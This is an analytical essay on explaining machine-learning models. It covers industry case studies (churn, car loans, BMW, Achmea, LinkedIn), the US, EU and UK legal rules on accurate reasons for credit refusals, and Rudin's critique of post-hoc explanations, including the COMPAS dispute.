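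Whether 30% is good depends on how many customers cancel overall. If 5% do, the better model's list contains six times as many leavers as a random list of the same length. A business analyst who had hoped for 80% or 90% said his expectations were "shattered, I guess". But the business's chief technology officer mainly wanted a list that included everyone who might leave. He said it would be "gold" to contact 2,700 customers a month if they included all 500 who might leave, though that list would be only 19% accurate by the data scientists' definition.

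The data scientists decided that some correct predictions were better than none. They replaced their yes-or-no labels with a ranking of customers by risk, partly to draw attention away from the 30%. They then showed two business analysts the results and a list of the features that had most influenced the models' predictions.

Within minutes, both analysts called the results useful. Performance figures came up once in the hour-long meeting, and nobody looked at individual customer accounts. The feature list persuaded the analysts. It included whether customers had enabled email and voice services and how much they used the platform. When the director of data science asked if the list matched their intuition, one analyst replied, "Definitely! These are things we already focus on."

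The models had picked up patterns the analysts believed in, but this match was poor evidence that the predictions were right, since the models were wrong about most of the customers they flagged. Some of the enthusiasm may also have been politeness towards the data science team.

The other analyst asked why a feature his business considered important wasn't in the top ten. The project manager answered that the business might already be acting on it. For example, if staff call every customer who stops logging in, those customers may no longer cancel more often than others, and the feature would then stop helping to predict cancellations. He added that the features now at the top would also drop if staff began to act on them.

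This could be true, but a feature can also rank low because it overlaps with another feature or because the model has missed something. The subscription records went back two years, so the team could have checked whether the feature used to matter more. Without such a check, almost any feature list could be taken as support for the models, because familiar features counted in their favour and the project manager could explain a missing one as a success of the business or as a discovery.

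In another project, business staff rejected a model because its results completely matched what they already knew, complaining that it gave "no new information". An explanation apparently had to be familiar enough for staff to believe but new enough to be worth paying for, and a faithful explanation may meet neither condition.

The analysts agreed to a pilot test to see whether acting on the predictions reduced cancellations. Passi and Jackson don't report the result.

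### A car-loan model that didn't get a pilot

The second project was for a business that sold lenders and car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. The business wanted to predict which leads a lender would finance. Credit scores would have helped, but it had them for only about 100,000 of its million leads, and only as ranges. The ranges differed between suppliers, so a score of 490 could appear as 476–525 or 451–500.

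The business analysts believed that lenders were very likely to approve anyone who scored above 500. The data scientist, Max, therefore trained a neural network to predict whether a lead's score was above 500. Leads in the 476–525 range could fall on either side, and every method he tried for handling them made the model less accurate. He finally deleted all the leads in that range, and the model reached 76% accuracy.

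Of the leads the model placed above 500, 76% really were above 500, which is impressive only if the share among all leads was much lower. The deletions also made the test easier than the real task. If a fifth of the leads the model would pick in practice fell in the deleted range, and half of those were truly above 500, the figure would drop to about 71%. Even a perfect model of this kind would predict credit scores rather than lenders' decisions.

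The business team received the figures in a slide presentation with a short note on the technique. Max explained how neural networks work, but the formulas soon overwhelmed his audience, who mostly wanted to know why the model made particular decisions. "We didn't like the numbers," the team's project manager said later, adding that no one had explained how the model produced its results.

Max thought explaining the decisions was "not that important" and compared the model to a child who learns to say "hi" back without anyone asking why. The director of data science said he could describe the algorithm and how the team had tested it, but not why one customer scored 0.9 and another 0.84. He asked for "implicit trust", followed by "explicit verification" in a pilot, and was willing to call the project a failure if the pilot went badly.

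The business team wouldn't agree even to the pilot, and Max went back to work on his model. A pilot would have been better evidence than any explanation, because it would have included borderline leads and real lenders. But an analyst at the business said that dealers who received a batch of leads they couldn't finance were likely to cancel their contracts. The team also had good reasons to doubt the 76%, so its refusal may have been sensible.

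Two projects are too few to show that a feature list determined whether a model was accepted, even though the 30% model with a list was accepted and the 76% model without one was rejected. The projects also involved different people, risks and definitions of accuracy, and the car-loan team disliked the figures as well as the lack of explanation.

A model that nobody uses earns nothing. Suppose a black box would be worth $1 million a year and a simpler, less accurate model $800,000, but colleagues have a 50% chance of accepting the black box and a 90% chance of accepting the simpler model. The expected values are $500,000 and $720,000, so the simpler model is the better project. If an added explanation raised the black box's chance of acceptance to 75%, its expected value would rise to $750,000, more than the simpler model's. A false explanation that raised acceptance as much would add the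 same value, which gives data scientists a reason to prefer persuasive explanations to faithful ones.

An explanation model could have answered the director's question about the two scores. LIME was already available, and SHAP can use one customer as the reference for the other and divide the gap between their scores among the features. But the answer would have explained a guess about credit scores, and the business team would still have had to decide whether credit scores were the right thing to predict. In *Making data science systems work*, Passi and Sengers (2020) likewise found that staff on a corporate project had to negotiate what a system should do and how to judge whether it worked.

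### BMW's explanations for different groups of staff

When a car breaks down outside its warranty, the dealer can ask BMW to contribute to the repair bill as goodwill. Fixed rules handled about half of 688,879 such requests, and human assessors handled the rest. BMW developed a gradient-boosting model that recommends how much to contribute, from 0% to 100%, but staff were reluctant to use it because they couldn't see how it worked. This was similar to the car-loan team's problem, but BMW added a second model to solve it.

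In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) first listed who needed an explanation, using the roles that Hong and colleagues describe. IT specialists were the model's builders, and assessors were its consumers. The breakers were business specialists at headquarters and in national sales companies, internal auditors, and quality managers.

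In a first survey, 36 staff rated several kinds of explanation, including rules, typical examples, "what if" statements and feature importance. The staff found every kind useful, but builders and breakers were most enthusiastic about feature importance for single decisions. The researchers had expected staff to prefer rules, because the company already used a rule-based system. They suspect that this system had become so complicated that it put people off rules.

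BMW's system uses separate programs for prediction and explanation. The first recommends a contribution and triggers the second, which runs Kernel SHAP and stores the result for staff to read. Each explanation takes up to 25 seconds and about 10 gigabytes of memory. The delay is acceptable because assessors don't look at requests immediately.

In a second survey, 23 staff compared four ways to present the results. Their favourite was a short text that lists the main factors for and against a payment and compares the recommendation with what the dealer asked for. Haas and colleagues relied on SHAP's built-in guarantee instead of testing fidelity. That guarantee covers all 26 features, but the text shows only the most influential ones and leaves out how much each contributes.

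The researchers tested stability by making small changes to 100 requests, such as adding a month to the car's age. The recommendation changed in at most 1% of cases. The two most important features changed in 4% of the explanations for labour costs and in none of those for parts. But the top five features changed in about half of the explanations for both, so assessors should put little weight on the lower-ranked features.

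To test faithfulness, the researchers replaced features with random values, starting with the most important, and found that the model's error rose quickly. This suggests that the explanations are faithful, although the test favors Kernel SHAP, which replaces features in the same way.

The typical respondent agreed that the explanation had increased their trust, that they would follow the recommendation because of it, and that it would help them work faster. These are opinions, and the study didn't compare assessors' decisions with and without explanations. Even with that comparison, it would be hard to say which decisions were better, because the model learned from assessors' past decisions and nobody knows whether those served BMW well.

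Haas and colleagues warn that greater trust could lead assessors to rely too much on the system, and suggest monitoring their decisions for signs of this. They also think many people in the first survey may not have understood how the methods differed. Staff helped refine the surveys and designs, which may have improved their attitude to the system regardless of what the explanations contained. BMW funded the study and employed two of its authors.

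### Fraud investigators who trusted conflicting explanations

At the Dutch insurer Achmea, staff trusted explanations that disagreed with one another. *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018) describes work on a model used to detect fraud in sick-leave insurance. Achmea had about 40,000 policies for training, only 129 of them labelled as fraud, and had combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each. Investigators received only a score for each policy and had to work out what might be wrong.

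The researchers built two dashboards. One showed how much each feature had contributed, calculated from the forests' own trees, and how the score would change if a single feature changed. The other showed a few simple rules for the policy being explained. A program extracted rules from the trees, shortened them, and checked them against similar, made-up policies that the original model had labelled. It then trained another random forest to choose the most relevant rules. This second dashboard also showed how faithful the rules were to the model.

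Five fraud experts were very positive about the explanations and preferred the rules, which they found clear and concise. The three explanation techniques picked out different features as important, but this didn't bother the experts or the company's data science teams, who trusted the explanations "even when provoked" to question them. The experts also mistook the explanations for accounts of what causes fraud.

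Collaris and colleagues think all three explanations may have been valid, since each technique measures something different. For instance, changing one feature at a time barely affected the score because the model relied on combinations of features. An investigator who sees a flat line might conclude that the feature doesn't matter, even though it matters a great deal in combination with others.

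Some rules made sense only to someone who knew how the company stored its data. For example, a rule could classify a policy as fraudulent if the sickness had lasted less than 50 years. The company had filled in missing values with numbers such as 9999, so the rule separated policies with a recorded duration from those without one. Such a rule can describe the model accurately and still mislead an investigator, but it could help a data scientist find the fault.

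Achmea used the dashboards to help investigators choose cases. The investigators still had to look into each suspicion before acting on it, which limits the harm from a misleading explanation. But they could miss fraud if an explanation made a suspicious policy look legitimate.

### LinkedIn's sales recommendations

LinkedIn uses models to predict which of the companies that buy its recruitment and training products will spend more or cancel. *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes a separate program that explains these predictions to the sales staff who look after those companies. By the end of 2020, the program's explanations had reached more than 5,000 sales representatives.

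CrystalCandle first scores the features with a method such as LIME or SHAP, though it can also use one that needs only the model's inputs and output scores. It then puts the values of the top features into sentences LinkedIn staff wrote in advance. A representative might read that a customer is extremely likely to buy more, and that this "is driven by" a 50% rise in views per job advertisement.

Readers could mistake this wording for a claim about causes. The sentences also give a feature's value but not whether it raised or lowered the score. *Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) shows a mock-up that lists the departure of 113 employees among the reasons a customer is very likely to spend more. A reader can't tell whether the departures raised the score, perhaps because the customer needs to recruit, or lowered it but were outweighed by other features. LinkedIn can also move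 reasons that staff can act on up the list, so the first reason isn't always the one that most affected the score.

Representatives reported some confusion. For example, when an early explanation listed a change in "distinct countries of job posts", they didn't know whether this meant the countries of the people viewing the advertisements or the countries where the customer wanted to recruit. The data scientists held working sessions with them and rewrote the descriptions. This made the features easier to understand, but Yang and colleagues don't report testing whether representatives knew how the explanations related to the model. Ten representatives gave the recommendations an average helpfulness rating of 3.5 out of 5.

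Representatives clicked on the new alerts more often than on older ones based on simple rules (5.9% against 2.4% for training products, and 2.3% against 1.7% for recruitment products). The new alerts had both a different model behind them and a different explanation, so either could be responsible. LinkedIn also ran three-month experiments in which representatives received alerts for only some of their customers:

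| Product and outcome | With alerts | Without alerts | Reported p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job advertisements: successful sales opportunities | 17.0% | 14.0% | 0.084 |
| Job advertisements: average spending | $65,733 | $32,626 | 0.074 |
| Recruiter tool: successful sales opportunities | 9.6% | 5.9% | 0.214 |
| Recruiter tool: average spending | $25,863 | $2,908 | 0.071 |

All four differences favour the alerts, but none is significant at the usual 5% level. The p-value for spending on job advertisements may be a mistake, since the published standard errors imply a much smaller one.

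A later system, Account Prioritizer, ranks a representative's existing customers by how much their spending is likely to grow or shrink. In a focus group, representatives said they needed reasons as well as scores, and wanted to check those reasons against their own knowledge. Jena and colleagues then ran a six-month experiment with about 9,000 customers. Each representative saw scores and explanations for a random half of their customers and nothing for the other half. Among representatives who looked at the system at least once, renewal sales relative to target were 8.08% higher for customers with scores and explanations than for those without.

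The experiment is good evidence that the system affected sales, but it can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions. That would require a third group of customers for whom representatives saw only the scores. The 8.08% figure may also overstate the benefit to LinkedIn, because representatives could have moved their effort from customers without scores to customers with them.

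LinkedIn reports that 85% of representatives adopted the system, but it counts anyone who viewed the scores at least once. Those who became regular users later had 20.4% better renewal results than similar colleagues who remained occasional users. The researchers matched the two groups on factors such as region, experience and customer size, but more motivated representatives may both use the system more and sell more.

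### Engineers who asked for a readable model

*AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper about a software toolkit for explaining models, describes a project at a chip factory. The manufacturer used a model to estimate chip quality during etching because standard measurements could take days and the equipment cost millions of dollars. The engineers wanted to improve production as well as predict its results, and they asked for a decision tree, which they were comfortable reading.

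The project team used information from an accurate neural network to train a small decision tree, which improved the tree's performance by about 13%. The tree's most important features included certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers that met the specification rose by 1.3%. According to *AI Explainability 360*, a 1% gain can be worth billions of dollars in this industry.

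The network helped to train the tree, but the engineers could use the tree to make predictions. They needed it to be accurate about chips, not faithful to the network. Changing the settings also tested whether the features affected quality, which comparing the tree with the network could not have done. The test is convincing only if nothing else in the factory changed at the same time, or if the engineers compared the adjusted machines with unadjusted ones.

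## Lending and the law: when the reasons must be true of the model

Unlike the chip engineers, who could test their explanation by changing a setting and counting good wafers, a refused loan applicant can rarely test hers. But United States law requires the lender to give her accurate reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rules that implement it, a lender that refuses credit must send an *adverse action notice* that either states the specific, principal reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. Congress added this duty in 1976 to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct mistakes and improve their credit.

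### What counts as an accurate reason

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, sets out the details in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*:

- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors the system scored, and can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
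- It must name the real factor even if the applicant wouldn't see what it has to do with credit.
- It doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough.
- No fixed number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help.

As worded, the commentary requires faithfulness rather than fidelity. If postcode was a main reason for a refusal, a notice based on a surrogate that leaves postcode out is inaccurate, however high the surrogate's fidelity. Shanklin and colleagues also read the commentary as requiring reasons that are faithful to the model. But the commentary doesn't mention explanation models, so a lender may use one if the reasons it produces are true.

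An explanation model may also cover only part of the decision. Under the policy FinRegLab describes, an employee reviews more closely applicants who score between 600 and 700. If she refuses an applicant, the notice must give reasons from both the score and her review.

The commentary doesn't prescribe a method for choosing reasons, but it gives two examples. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average, either that of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or that of all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 40 points for card balances and 50 for payment history. Applicants who just passed average 70 on each, while all applicants average 75 and 95. Her bigger shortfall is on card balances when she is compared with those who just passed (30 points against 20), but on payment history when she is compared with all applicants (45 against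 35). So even for a simple scorecard, a lender can lawfully put either reason first.

Both examples need a separate score for each factor. A scorecard provides them, but a model made of several hundred trees doesn't, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. Lenders with such models therefore use an explanation tool to produce a number for each factor.

### From a complex model to a notice

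*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo, describes one procedure for choosing the reasons. The lender groups related features into factors it can name in a notice, such as credit history. It then picks an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and the profile's score among the factors. The lender gives the factors with the largest shares as its reasons.

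Shanklin and colleagues examined what this procedure does when factors interact. In their example, a short credit history and high card use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other:

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Past delinquency | 3 | 3 |
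| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the card-use figure was a credit bureau's mistake, the notice would give her no reason to check it. A notice with four reasons would avoid this problem here, but not for a model with dozens of factors.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. The applicant in the earlier example has both a bankruptcy and very high balances, and each is enough on its own for a refusal, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules don't settle how to treat joint effects.

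They do find that the rules support choosing a reference close to the pass mark, because a notice should explain why the applicant was refused instead of approved. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this, but their illustration uses a profile with favourable values on every feature. Comparing an applicant with such a strong customer could produce a reason for refusal that also applies to many approved customers.

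### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders must give applicants specific and accurate reasons for refusing them, even when a model is too complex for the lender to identify those reasons accurately. Lenders may not use a model that prevents them from giving such reasons, and not understanding their own model is no defence. The data science director in the car-loan project couldn't explain why one customer scored 0.9 and another 0.84, so he would have had a legal problem if a lender had used his model to refuse people.

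The circular dealt with explanation models only in an endnote. The CFPB noted there that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that a lender has to be able to check their accuracy, which it warned might be impossible for less interpretable models. It therefore accepted approximations that the lender could check, but it didn't say what check would be enough.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said a lender may not tick the nearest reason on the checklist in Regulation B's sample forms if it isn't the real reason. For example, if a model refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not comply. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. A faithful explanation of a model can therefore become an inaccurate notice when the lender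 translates it into a standard phrase.

Neither circular is in force in late 2026. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), because it wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where that would reduce the burden on companies. The CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but in November 2026 Shanklin and colleagues still listed both circulars as withdrawn. The copy of the 2022 circular on the CFPB's website carries no withdrawal notice, so it is easy to mistake for current guidance.

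The National Consumer Law Center, a US non-profit, writes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the CFPB didn't dispute the content of any of the documents. This is true of the two circulars, which the CFPB didn't criticize individually. But the notice also claims that many of the CFPB's past interpretations were inconsistent with the statutes, including a withdrawn 2023 opinion on bank customers' requests for account information.

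The withdrawal didn't change lenders' legal duty to give accurate reasons. The circulars were never binding, and much of the 2023 one repeated official commentary that still applies, including the rule against just ticking the nearest reason on a form. The withdrawal did remove the CFPB's explicit statement that lenders must validate post-hoc approximations, but it is hard to see how a lender could know its reasons were accurate without some check. Enforcement may be weaker, since the CFPB said it would limit its own to what the statutes require, though state attorneys general and other federal agencies can also act.

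A later change to Regulation B also left the notice requirements unchanged. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the CFPB removed liability for policies that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. Neutral criteria remain unlawful if a lender deliberately designs or applies them as stand-ins for a protected characteristic. The change took effect on 21 July 2026. Accurate reasons are now more important in one respect, because a notice that named income when the model had used postcode could hide evidence that the lender used postcode as a deliberate stand-in.

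### Testing explanation tools on credit models

Whether explanation tools can supply accurate reasons is partly an empirical question. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study by FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, tested tools from technology companies and free ones. They trained four models of their own on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017: a logistic regression, a small neural network, and two complex models, a boosted-tree model and a large neural network that used hundreds of features. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the boosted trees ranked the defaulter as riskier 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression.

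The researchers then sampled 3,000 applicants whose predicted chance of default was above 10% under the boosted-tree model, and treated them as refused. Each tool had to identify four features that drove each refusal. Five companies did this task, and the researchers ran four versions of the free tools SHAP and LIME themselves.

Blattner and colleagues call what they measured fidelity, but it is closer to faithfulness, because they tested the features each tool named instead of comparing two models' outputs. They used two tests:

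- **Similar applicants.** They found other applicants who resembled the refused one on the four named features, and checked whether the model would refuse them too.
- **Changed features.** They improved the named features and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. They compared this with the effect of improving random features, or features closely correlated with the named ones.

The test with similar applicants can miss cases where a tool names one feature but the model uses another that is correlated with it. If the tool names income and length of residence when the model uses postcode, applicants who match on the named features will often have similar postcodes, so the model will refuse them too. Changing the features is a better check, because raising income would not change the prediction if the model ignored it, while improving a correlated feature that the model used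 would lower the predicted risk.

| How the tool chose its four features | Tools | Simple models | Complex models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest SHAP shares that raised the risk | 3 commercial, 1 free | Did well | Did well |
| Largest SHAP shares in either direction | 1 commercial, 1 free | Did well | Struggled |
| LIME | 1 commercial, 2 free | Did well | Struggled |

Some tools did no better than naming correlated or even random features. The two SHAP groups differed even though both start from the same kind of numbers. Suppose high card balances raise an applicant's risk by 0.9 and a long credit history lowers it by 1.2. A tool that ignores direction would list her long history as the first reason for refusing her, although it helped her. A lender can therefore use a suitable explanation model and still send wrong reasons because of one setting.

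Tools that did well in the tests also tended to give similar results. They sometimes identified different features for complex models, but most of these differences disappeared when the researchers grouped related features. For example, one tool might identify mortgage payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, but both would lead to the same reason in a notice. This is more reassuring than Krishna and colleagues' findings on disagreement between tools, at least for notices, which use broad categories.

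The companies also had to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year, and even the best tools were less successful at this. In the complex models, each feature had so little weight that changing a few was often not enough unless the changes were unrealistically large. The predicted effect of a change can also be wrong. For example, an applicant who pays off her cards with a personal loan may improve her score much less than expected. These problems don't make a notice unlawful, because the law requires lenders to give the reasons for a refusal but doesn't require them to explain how to get approved.

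The results suggest that well-chosen tools can find relevant features even in complex models, but not that the resulting notices would comply with the law. Nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, so Blattner and colleagues could only compare the tools with each other and with random or correlated features. Beating random features is a much lower standard than including every principal reason. The credit bureau had also hidden the names of some features, so the researchers couldn't test how a lender would turn features into the wording of a notice. Compressing hundreds of features into four phrases may lose much of the information. A lender would also need to check accuracy separately for different groups of applicants, since surrogates can fit some groups worse than others.

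Commentators are often more confident about post-hoc methods. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), analysts have argued that many of these methods can comply with Regulation B, although the rules still make lenders cautious and may lead them to prefer interpretable models. That argument is about what the rules allow, and neither the commentary nor the circulars approve any particular tool.

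### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

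The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

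The words "actually applied" point to the system that made the assessment, rather than a surrogate that imitates it. The Court didn't rule on surrogates, so we can only infer whether one could satisfy the GDPR. A company may not need a surrogate to give the kind of answer the Court suggested, because it can change the data, run the original model again and report the new result. Using SHAP values instead would be riskier, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these values can't reliably show what a small change would do.

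Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right. If a decision that relies on one of the Act's listed high-risk systems significantly affects someone, they can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The listed systems include most of those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

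This wording concerns the decision more than how the model works. A bank could perhaps answer by saying that a credit score led to the refusal and naming the main factors behind it. That may leave more room for an approximation than the Court's wording in Dun & Bradstreet, but an approximation that named the wrong factors would misstate the main elements of the decision.

When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set this right to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from those requirements, but it depends on which systems count as high-risk, so delaying the requirements could raise doubts about when the right starts to apply. Lenders and applicants may want to check the Act's amended text before relying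 on the 2026 date.

### The UK's guidance on supplementary models

New rulings of the EU court no longer bind the UK. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers "supplementary models" for explaining opaque systems in *Annexe 3*, which is guidance rather than legislation. *Annexe 3* accepts approximations and lists the uses and limitations of surrogates, LIME, SHAP and other methods.

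Many of the ICO's warnings match the evidence. It notes that surrogates often miss complicated relationships between features, that small changes to LIME's neighbourhood can greatly change the explanation, and that SHAP's sampling assumes features are independent. It is less cautious about measuring quality, recommending R² as a good measure of how accurately a surrogate approximates the original model. That is reasonable for outputs, but a UK lender could report a high R² for a surrogate that relies on the wrong features.

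The ICO also differs from the EU court on statements about what would have changed the result. It considers them useful to applicants but recommends combining them with other explanations, because they reveal little about harmful interactions inside the model. An applicant might learn that a smaller loan would have been approved without learning that the model counts her postcode against her.

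## Whether an approximation explains, and whether to build two models

The ICO accepts approximations as explanations of opaque models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks organisations that make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start, so that they don't need approximations. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the case, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) restates it for people who analyse data at work.

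### Rudin's case against a second model

The argument has five main parts:

- An explanation model can't match the predictive model everywhere. If it did, it would be equal to the predictive model, and nobody would need the original.
- An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust them, and so can't trust the original model either.
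- Two models can agree and still use different features.
- An explanation can leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two heat maps of one photograph, one for why it might show a Siberian husky and one for why it might show a transverse flute. They look almost the same, so they show where the network is looking but not what it does with what it finds there.
- Developers have to look for faults in two models instead of one.

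Rudin would call these approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani's theorem supports the third point, but the first two need closer examination.

### Whether an explanation has to be wrong

Vidal and colleagues' exact copies of random forests show why Rudin's first step is sound for a surrogate of a whole model. If the copy is small enough to read, as it was for the credit data, the bank can use it to make decisions. A copy with 890 leaves matches the forest but explains very little. The argument also applies to surrogates that are not exact, because one with very high fidelity is almost as accurate as the original and could replace it. The bank may still have needed the black box to find the surrogate, just as the chip factory used a neural network to train its decision tree.

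The step fails for explanations of single decisions. A random forest gives the same output throughout each box of its input space, so a bank might truthfully tell an applicant that it would still have refused her at any level of card use between 80% and 95%, with everything else unchanged. That statement could be exactly right and still be no use for scoring other applicants. The same is true of "we would have approved a loan of €8,000", which the bank can check by running its model once. Explanations from LIME and SHAP are often not exactly right, but Rudin's argument doesn't show that every local explanation must be inexact.

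The step also doesn't apply to summaries that make no predictions. The statement "Changing the postcode alone reverses 4% of decisions" has no fidelity to measure, because it gives no output for any applicant. It is either true or false of the model, and the bank can check it by changing only the postcodes and rerunning the model.

Rudin's 90% argument conflates matching outputs with correct reasons. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the bank's model on 900 of 1,000 applicants. The bank has both outputs, so it can identify the 100 disagreements and withhold the surrogate's reasons in those cases. The other 900 explanations may still be wrong, because the surrogate may have reached the same outputs from different features. The share of true explanations could be far below 90%, and the bank can't determine it by counting matching outputs. Rudin's figure therefore overstates the problem of mismatched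 outputs, which the bank can detect, and may understate the problem of wrong reasons.

People can distrust the explanation and still trust the predictive model. A bank can have years of repayment data showing that a model predicts well, even if the bank doesn't know why. The data scientists who saw Kaur and colleagues' scrambled SHAP charts mistakenly lost confidence in the model instead of the charts.

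A second model adds to what developers must troubleshoot, but it can also help them find faults in the first. LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on message headers, and Rudin and Carlson acknowledge that an explanation sometimes reveals that a network was using the wrong part of an image. Explanations are safer for finding faults than for ruling them out. If an explanation suggests that a classifier uses message headers, a developer can delete the headers and test the classifier again. If the explanation lists only sensible features, the model may still use something it missed, and the developer has nothing in particular to test.

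### The dispute over COMPAS and race

Rudin's main example is the COMPAS risk score. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, were 45% more likely to get a score that predicted a future crime, and 77% more likely to get one that predicted a violent crime. Its analysis allowed for criminal history, later offences, age and gender.

ProPublica got these figures by fitting a regression to the scores, so the regression was in effect a surrogate for COMPAS. According to Rudin and Carlson, ProPublica concluded from the race coefficient that COMPAS depends on race. But race was correlated with age and criminal history in these data, and a regression that models age badly can attribute some of age's effect to race.

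Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct how the COMPAS score depends on age. They looked at the lowest score at each age, reasoning that those defendants had nothing else counting against them. These scores fell by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that, whereas the COMPAS manual implied that they would fall along a straight line.

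The regression in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sorts defendants into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), although Rudin and colleagues describe it as linear in age. The grouping has a weakness similar to that of a linear term, because it ignores age differences within each group.

Rudin and colleagues' formula puts the age part of the score at about −1.58 at age 25 and −2.40 at age 45. Suppose the middle group contains only people of those two ages, and 70% of its Black defendants are 25, compared with 40% of its white defendants. The average score would be 0.25 points higher for Black defendants even if COMPAS did not use race, and a regression that controlled for age only by group would attribute those 0.25 points to race. Black defendants in Broward County did tend to be younger, so some of ProPublica's race effect could have arisen this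 way.

Rudin and colleagues tested how much of the effect was real by subtracting the age part from the scores and training four kinds of model to predict the rest, with and without race. For the general score, boosted trees had a typical error of 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. The researchers conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

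That is a reasonable reading, but it is weaker than Rudin and Carlson's later statement that machine learning gives no evidence for ProPublica's claim. Adding race reduced the error by 0.008 to 0.014 in all eight comparisons. The researchers also lacked the answers to 22 questions about work, education and substance use that feed into the scores, and race could be a proxy for those answers. Their reconstruction approximates a model they couldn't see, and they say outsiders can't verify it.

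ProPublica's result is easier to defend as a summary of the scores, which is how Rudin thinks people should describe approximating models. As a summary, it shows that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar recorded histories, whatever the cause. That difference could matter to a defendant even if race isn't an input to the scores.

ProPublica also found that COMPAS mislabelled white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. It found this by comparing scores with later offences, which requires no surrogate. Rudin and colleagues answer that a model based on age alone would look just as unfair by this measure. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by criminologists, rejects ProPublica's statistics more broadly and concludes that it failed to show racial bias.

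Northpointe (now equivant), the company that owns COMPAS, also disputed the reconstruction. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes its reply that the formula in the manual was only an informal description. Agencies using COMPAS have full access to the scoring process, according to the company, but defendants do not.

equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* also corrects a common claim that the risk score uses 137 inputs, since most of those items assess a defendant's needs. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses no more than 26. This weakens one of Rudin's other objections, that long questionnaires invite typing errors. If 1% of answers are wrong, 73% of forms with 130 answers contain at least one error, but only 23% of those with 26 answers do.

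Publishing the formula would have settled most of these questions. Without it, ProPublica and its critics both had to argue from approximations.

### Models that are useful but false

One reply to Rudin is that people can learn from models that are false in places, as philosophers of science widely accept. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up no space and didn't attract one another. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists model an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These *idealisations* simplify a complicated system, show which details can be ignored, and isolate the pattern of interest.

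LIME can be defended in the same way. It treats a neural network as a weighted sum, which is false, and gives many features a weight of zero, which is usually false too. But if the network's output near this applicant depends mainly on two features, the weighted sum identifies them, while they would be hard to find among the millions of numbers in a full description of the network. A surrogate can therefore help people understand the original model even though it works differently and sometimes gives different outputs.

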